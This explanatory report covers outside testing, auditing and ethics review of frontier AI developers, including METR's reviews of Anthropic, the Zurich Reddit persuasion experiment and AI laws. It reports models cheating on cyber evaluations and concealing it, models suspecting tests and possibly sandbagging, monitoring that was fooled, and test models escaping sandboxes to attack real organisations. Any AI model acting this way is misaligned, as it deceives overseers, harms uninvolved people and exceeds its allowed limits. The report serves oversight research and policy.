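The models also had no human help, which may have held them back. The institute thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results, which it describes as a minimum.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or could evade a capable security team. But it noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

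OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that customers get stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both points are fair. The test measured what the models could do if those safeguards failed, and finding out how easily they fail would require a separate test. The public saw the results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

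### What does a pass prove?

If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can clearly do so under those conditions. The result is harder to interpret when a model fails at something dangerous or behaves well.

The gap between tests and real use is part of the difficulty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that this gap is very hard to close. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when testers test a whole system or several agents working together than when they test a single model.

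Rare failures are easy to miss even when the situations are realistic. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 tasks. A tester who runs 300 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need to run about 3,000 tasks. If customers gave Heron a million tasks, they would run into about 1,000 failures.

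Testers can also miss an ability that a model has. In May 2026 the UK institute reported hacking results under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) notes that this limit made comparison easier but understated what the models could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. With only 2.5 million, the model would almost certainly have failed, and a careless reader might have concluded that it lacked the ability.

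Scores can be too high as well. The institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and others worked around network restrictions. When the testers asked about it, the models admitted cheating less than half the time. A tester who sees only the final score may credit a model with solving a problem when it looked up the answer. The institute now uses human reviewers and an AI monitor to look for cheating.

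Finally, the product may change after the test. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, tested a month after the original launch, solved one of the institute's simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. SecureBio saw the refusal rate on one task rise from 2.1% to 100% between two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. That change was an improvement, but a later update could undo it.

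### When a model suspects a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently during the test. In one pre-release test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The 96% figure comes from a single test and measures how often the model asked itself whether it was being tested, not how often it concluded that it was or changed its behaviour. The model might ask itself the same question during ordinary work. Without knowing how often it does, nobody can tell from this figure how well it distinguishes tests from real use.

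Anthropic has a measure that is more closely tied to behaviour. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, the readings linked that awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers don't know whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or by how much.

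Testers cannot reliably tell from what a model writes whether it has recognized a test. In earlier tests by the UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The institute's researchers have also tracked the properties that let an overseer catch an AI agent doing something wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of these are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

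Anthropic has warned that models could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company has tried to make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on transcripts of real internal work, but acknowledges that its ways of measuring whether models detect that they are being tested are imperfect.

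Models can also be wrong about being in a test. In 2026 the UK institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, as was normal for its hacking tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to attack people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. The institute no longer provides internet access by default.

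In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

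A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore undermines good results more than bad ones. A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, but one that attacks people it believes are simulated may also attack real people it mistakes for simulated ones. Tests of ability have a similar asymmetry, because a model could fake a failure, but GPT-6.2 Astra could not have faked getting into Zero Energy.

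Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best forms of evidence about safety. The forum's members make their living from evaluations, but he is probably right, because the alternatives are to trust the developer's assurances or wait for something to go wrong after release. Even Mallen, who is sceptical about how far results apply beyond the test, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue some longer-term goal. The Zero Energy test had a setup error and used a small network that nobody was defending, but its results still gave the National Cyber Security Centre good reason to tell organisations that their cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

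## What would auditing the whole company add?

Somebody has to examine the company to find out whether a thief could copy the weights of Heron, the imaginary model, and whether managers would have held it back after a bad result. Outside testers would not know either of these things, even if they found nothing wrong with the model.

### What a model test leaves out

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate test can give a false impression of a company. For example, the testers may have seen only its safest model. Developers run many versions at once, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer gets, and Heron may be safer than the others.

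Weak security can also make a good test result irrelevant. A developer may protect its public product well but leave its training computers exposed. Anyone who stole Heron's weights could run it without the safeguards that the testers examined. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have had research secrets stolen, and think there are probably more.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Testers who tried a version with working classifiers would probably have missed it too.

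Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An AI model would have found this much harder, because the monitors read a model's written reasoning but not the researcher's notes. Still, no test of a Claude model could have revealed these weaknesses, because they were in the software around it.

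Finally, people have to read the monitors' alerts and decide what to do about bad results. A safety team may be too small, or may feel pressure to approve a model before its launch date. Auditors can check for both problems by interviewing staff and comparing their answers with records of past releases. They can also ask how the company used its computing power. If a tenth of it is unaccounted for, the company may be training a model it hasn't disclosed, or it may keep poor records.

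### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor could spend three weeks on these questions or several years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors see | What they take on trust | Time and rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one AI system; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots |
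| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal workings of the main systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Anything they ask for, including all models, training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
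| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no sign that Heron can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the developer's tests and check whether managers followed the company's release rules. These checks can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but a determined company could probably still hide a training run.

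AAL-3 auditors would probably find a large hidden run. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company is cheating. The United States and China might assume this of each other's developers if they agreed on common safety rules.

Neither level is feasible yet, mainly because it is so hard for auditors to know they have seen everything. An employee can switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of them, including three at METR, work for organisations that do this kind of checking, so they have some stake in the demand for it.

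### METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports

METR's work on Anthropic is the closest thing to such audits so far. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, from October 2025, among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by planting flaws in code. METR read the full report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

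METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found two parts of the argument weak. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. And Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey asking 16 employees whether it could replace a junior researcher within three months, given better tools. Five first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their minds after Anthropic contacted them.

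Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in the others. Readers of Anthropic's report would not have known about these problems if METR had not mentioned them.

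The public could not check the five withheld passages. METR thought Anthropic had good reasons to withhold them, though METR would have published part of one. METR also made one of its objections vaguer at Anthropic's request. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but people would probably have noticed, because it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way.

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and this time concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had again relied mainly on the staff survey, and METR now had the list of questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer staff could give to the key question was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would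 have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

Anthropic had also reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked partial automation. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but the same survey could easily mislead it about a later model.

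METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, and published two reviews, one of the original report and one that assumed the correction. Outsiders could not check the company's internal tests or its data on how fast research was speeding up. Even METR saw only summaries of the conversations in which employees changed their answers.

### The four-company report

Later in May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not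 make it very hard to shut down.

METR made its own assessment here, so it had no company report to dispute. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response, but the companies could not block the report. This gave METR more editorial freedom than it had in its reviews of Anthropic.

The companies still had a good deal of influence. Any of them could have left without the public being told, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR avoided inviting comparisons between them, so the summary doesn't show whose monitoring was weakest.

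METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Many careful researchers would leave out such claims anyway, but METR might have tried harder to establish them if it had not needed the companies' cooperation again.

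### The November assessment and its redactions

METR's next assessment of Anthropic went much deeper, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The assessment resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it covered a single question.

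METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the speed-up. The public version put it at less than a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after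 METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models, not anything it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing secrets. The missing evidence matters because the test scores alone implied a speed-up of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed them.

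Some of the evidence METR could publish was weaker. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR had questioned whether employees can judge how AI affects their own work, and the same doubt applies to these answers.

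Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep them from the public, but not from a second auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work so that others with the same access can repeat its key steps. A second team could then confirm or reject METR's estimate without helping rivals.

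### Evaluators who work inside the company

Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the company's deal with Accenture was its first step towards doing so. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Together that is at least $400 million a year. Brundage and colleagues guessed that even their most demanding audits would cost several million, so either their guess is far too low or most of this money will pay for other things.

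On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that such evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture seems not to meet this condition. In December 2025 it agreed to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude, days after announcing a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic and Accenture also planned to invest together in a centre for designing new AI products. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, its consultants would have a harder time selling it.

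METR's arrangement is better. Since October, six of its staff have had desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

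Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Those in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish, although Anthropic says it may expand these rights later.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

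### Dependence on money and on access

METR is probably as free of company money as any major private evaluator. Donations fund it, but it also uses free tokens from developers for its own research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

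David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this does not rule out money from people who have invested in those companies.

Access is probably the bigger problem. Even an evaluator with many donors may not get to see a developer's next model if it loses the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can pressure evaluators to soften their conclusions. METR contradicted Anthropic in both May and November and kept its access, which is encouraging. But Anthropic had invited the scrutiny, and nobody knows how a less willing developer would have reacted.

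### How could auditors become more independent?

The common pool that Anthropic and others favour would free auditors from depending on one client's fee. Brundage and colleagues also consider a levy on the industry, payments from large customers, and payments from insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk but may ignore losses they don't cover. They recommend more research before anyone picks a funding model, because there is little evidence beyond studies like the Gujarat experiment. A pool would also need someone to run it and some way to make reluctant companies pay, and it would not improve auditors' access, as METR's position shows.

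Assigning auditors would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Most of these evaluators' organisations specialise, so a random draw could send biologists to inspect a company's network security. An assigned auditor may also work for the developer's rivals and could leak information to them. Anthropic already withholds the design of its models from METR's team, partly for fear of such leaks.

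Staff who move between developers and auditors create another conflict of interest. An auditor who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to be lenient, and one who used to work there may still own shares. Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move, would help, but they would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors own no shares in the company, while recent employees do narrow technical jobs and disclose what they own. A lead auditor could then be in charge in name only while a subcontractor does the real work, so they also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

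A right to publish without the company's approval would be easy to grant, and METR now has it. But as the November redactions show, a company that cannot veto a conclusion can still remove most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want arbitration when auditors and companies disagree about redactions, and they want the company's board, and sometimes regulators, to receive the full report. A company that loses control over publication may respond by showing auditors less. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do, but that works only if the company can't end the audit.

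The most ambitious proposal is Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors", which would set standards, repeat some audits to check their quality, and fine bad auditors or take away their accreditation. It could also protect good auditors, since those with little money may refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. If that protection were too broad, neither the developer nor the auditor would have to pay for a disaster they should have prevented.

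Such a body would take years to set up and would compete with developers for the same few experts. A government or the industry could also capture it. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint its board and give outsiders significant representation, though a board that answers to many parties may be slow to discipline anyone. In the meantime, they want evaluators to set up their own accreditation programme, which would be quicker but would leave the evaluators regulating themselves.

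## Who reviews AI research before anything is released?

Auditors of AI developers mostly examine models and records that already exist. University ethics boards review some research before it starts and can ask a researcher to change or drop a study, but very little AI research goes through them.

### What ethics boards look at

Institutional review boards at American universities check how a study treats its participants, and researchers may not collect data from them until the board approves. The boards grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

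In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain why most AI research falls outside this system. The federal rules cover research about human subjects, and many boards decide that a study of an algorithm has none, even if the algorithm could later help decide who gets a loan. Under the rules, boards also should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. So a board might review a survey of 20 students about a chatbot, but not a project to make the chatbot better at hacking.

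Researchers who study what people write online often skip review too. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Some of the others may have had approval without mentioning it.

Companies usually have no equivalent of these boards. The American boards began as a condition of taking public money, and frontier developers mostly pay for their own research. Microsoft's research arm has run an ethics review since 2013 that also considers effects on communities and societies, but Bernstein and colleagues call this broader view rare. Microsoft runs the review itself, so it is also a form of self-regulation.

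### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, counted 1,532 from 33 accounts in the archive that the forum's moderators later released.

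For some comments, one AI model first guessed the other person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that another could tailor its argument. The first model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In other comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed some identity or personal experience in 43% of the comments. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

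*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft summary, reported that the tailored comments won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 3% for comments by people. The researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which were more than half of the 1,061 they had commented on.

The summary also said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university gave 404 Media a quite different account for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules in full. The university added that this advice was "not legally binding".

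The forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The researchers admitted breaking them when they contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended. They argued that telling users would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

The moderators complained to the university about the experiment and told the forum's users about it in April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but refused to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before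 future experiments. Swissinfo reported that a data protection commissioner was also considering an investigation.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, described what she would have checked in the Zurich study. A study without consent should carry only everyday risks, answer a worthwhile question that no other method can answer, and tell people afterwards so they can withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, which the Zurich study did not have. It is debatable whether another method could have answered its question. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on downloaded discussions from the same forum, which is less realistic but deceives nobody.

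Hurst admits that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist. An ethics committee approves a plan, but a language model can write things that nobody planned. The researchers did look at what the AI wrote and evidently saw nothing wrong, so someone independent also needs to check the output during the study.

The committee had attached conditions that it could not enforce, and the researchers ignored at least one of them, but a reader of the summary would have thought that the committee had cleared the study. American boards have more power because researchers need their approval to start, but these boards also depend on what researchers tell them. The study was of human beings, which is the kind of research that ethics boards exist to check.

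### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to cover risks that ordinary review boards leave out. One of Stanford's AI institutes does not release grant money until the researchers have completed the review. Applicants describe how their project could harm society, or particular groups in it, and how they will address those harms. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one, and the review panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.

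In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room. Another team was working on sensors that detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. That team promised to explain in every paper why its privacy protections matter, but an employer could easily ignore the explanation.

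Bernstein and colleagues report that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A third of the lead researchers did not answer, some had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and nobody compared their projects with unreviewed ones.

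Stanford's panel, like Zurich's committee, only makes recommendations, and the institute has the final say over funding. But researchers have to address the panel's concerns before they receive funding, while they can still change their plans. The panel also plans to review each project every year. Other funders make less use of the application stage. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that public funders tend to ask about benefits to society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms.

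### Ethics flags at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at a few large conferences, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems as well as technical ones. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after reviewers flag a paper. The team collected 47,893 submissions to another major conference, ICLR, from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of them, about 5%, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The team then searched for later versions of the flagged papers that authors had withdrawn or ICLR had rejected, and found 446.

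In 217 of these, the authors had made no visible change to address the problem. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on possible harms. They had changed the research itself or how they handled it in only 76 (17%), for instance by removing names from data or adding a safety test.

Some authors made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the conference rejected their papers. The next conference has different reviewers, who may never hear that the paper was flagged. Authors had also usually collected their data and run their experiments before anyone raised a concern, so fixing the problem might have meant starting again.

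The 17% doesn't measure how well conference reviews work overall, because it leaves out accepted papers, over which reviewers have the most influence, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some flags may also have been wrong. In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Some authors may also have changed their research for other reasons.

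Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, which concerns were flagged in earlier submissions and how they responded. This would take little effort and make it harder to escape a concern by resubmitting. They also suggest a separate ethics submission early in a project, which would be better timed but take much more work.

### When companies' tests reached real organisations

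In the summer of 2026, three AI developers disclosed that models had attacked real organisations while being tested for hacking ability. OpenAI made the first disclosure on July 21, announcing that several models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

This news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. On August 5, Meta said one of its models had also hacked another company's service (News, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, 2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases.

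OpenAI's models found their own way onto the internet. The Claude and Meta models got online through a connection that was open by mistake in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic and Meta both used. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then concluded that it was simulated after all, and an unreleased research model stopped.

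Outside testers can therefore create risks as well as find them. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said either could have noticed the problem sooner by checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran.

The victims did not reveal any of the Anthropic cases, and the two organisations the company managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Meta learned of its incident from Irregular. Like the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, the organisations that the models attacked had become part of research without agreeing to it. But an American ethics board would probably not have reviewed a test of a model's hacking skills, because it would have seen no human subjects in it.

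### Does the EU's research exemption cover such tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the Commission sent both companies formal questions about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring.

The companies may not have broken any European law. The EU's AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. But a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that while the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

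In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Its unnamed sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Officially, the Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies.

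Under the official's reading, two developers could run the same careless test, and only the one whose model got out would come under the Act. That might still encourage caution, since neither could be sure its model would stay contained, but the Commission could not step in beforehand. The argument about risk assessment addresses the carelessness itself, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. The companies may have another defence, because the incidents happened before August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules.

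### Should outsiders review internal use and training runs?

METR wants outside assessors to regularly examine the risks of every frontier developer's internal use of AI, whether or not the company is about to release anything. A stricter rule would require approval before a large training run. The review would then happen before the developer had spent most of the money, when changing plans is cheapest. But the model would not exist yet, so reviewers could check only the company's plans and security.

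Approving training runs would also have done little to prevent the incidents of 2026, which arose from how companies tested models they had already trained. A reviewer who checked the test environments and read the records would have had a better chance of preventing them. No reviewer could approve each of 141,006 test runs in advance, but an outside team could approve the environment and then read a random sample of the results. Outside review also seems more urgent now that, by METR's estimate, AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

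A general duty of this kind would be much harder for universities to meet. Having two people check each ICLR submission from 2021 to 2026 for ethical problems, following Stanford's model, would have required almost 96,000 readings, mostly of papers that worried none of the reviewers. Researchers would also have to wait for approval and show unpublished ideas to possible competitors. Academics do some of the independent checking of AI companies, so requiring them to get permission first could weaken existing oversight.

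A threshold based on computing power would exempt nearly all university projects. It would also exempt a small laboratory that downloads an open-weight model and tests the model's hacking skills on a poorly isolated network, even though such a test could harm strangers much as Anthropic's tests did. For such experiments, it would make sense to require a second person to confirm that the test machines cannot reach real systems, which is a small burden compared with a full ethics review.

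Frontier developers can afford much more, and there are few enough that outsiders could properly review each one's internal use. The reviewers would need the power to return during the work and stop a test if the company had ignored their conditions. The Zurich committee did not have that power.

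## Which laws require outside review?

Of the main AI laws in force in December 2026, only China's makes a company wait for officials before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Developers do not need the European Union's permission to release a model, but the EU can order a dangerous one off the market. American states mostly require developers to publish information and report accidents, and Congress has not passed any of its bills on the subject.

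| Law | Who is covered | What is reviewed | Who reviews | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety frameworks, release reports, incident reports | State officials and the public, as readers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
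| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | A state office and the public, as readers | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | The developer's compliance | An auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; audits begin January 1, 2028 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and evaluators | The checkers themselves | The state | – | Signed in September 2026 |
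| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Tests, risk assessments, security, incidents | The European Commission, and outside evaluators under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Compliance with the Act | Usually the maker, sometimes an approved outside body | The same for large companies | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
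| China, generative AI filing | Public services that could influence opinion | Answers, training data, safeguards | Provincial and national internet regulators | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

### Reading what developers publish

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Heron's report would cover the model's intended uses, the risks the developer assessed and how much outsiders took part in the assessment. The developer could report that none did and still comply, because the law does not require outsiders to take part.

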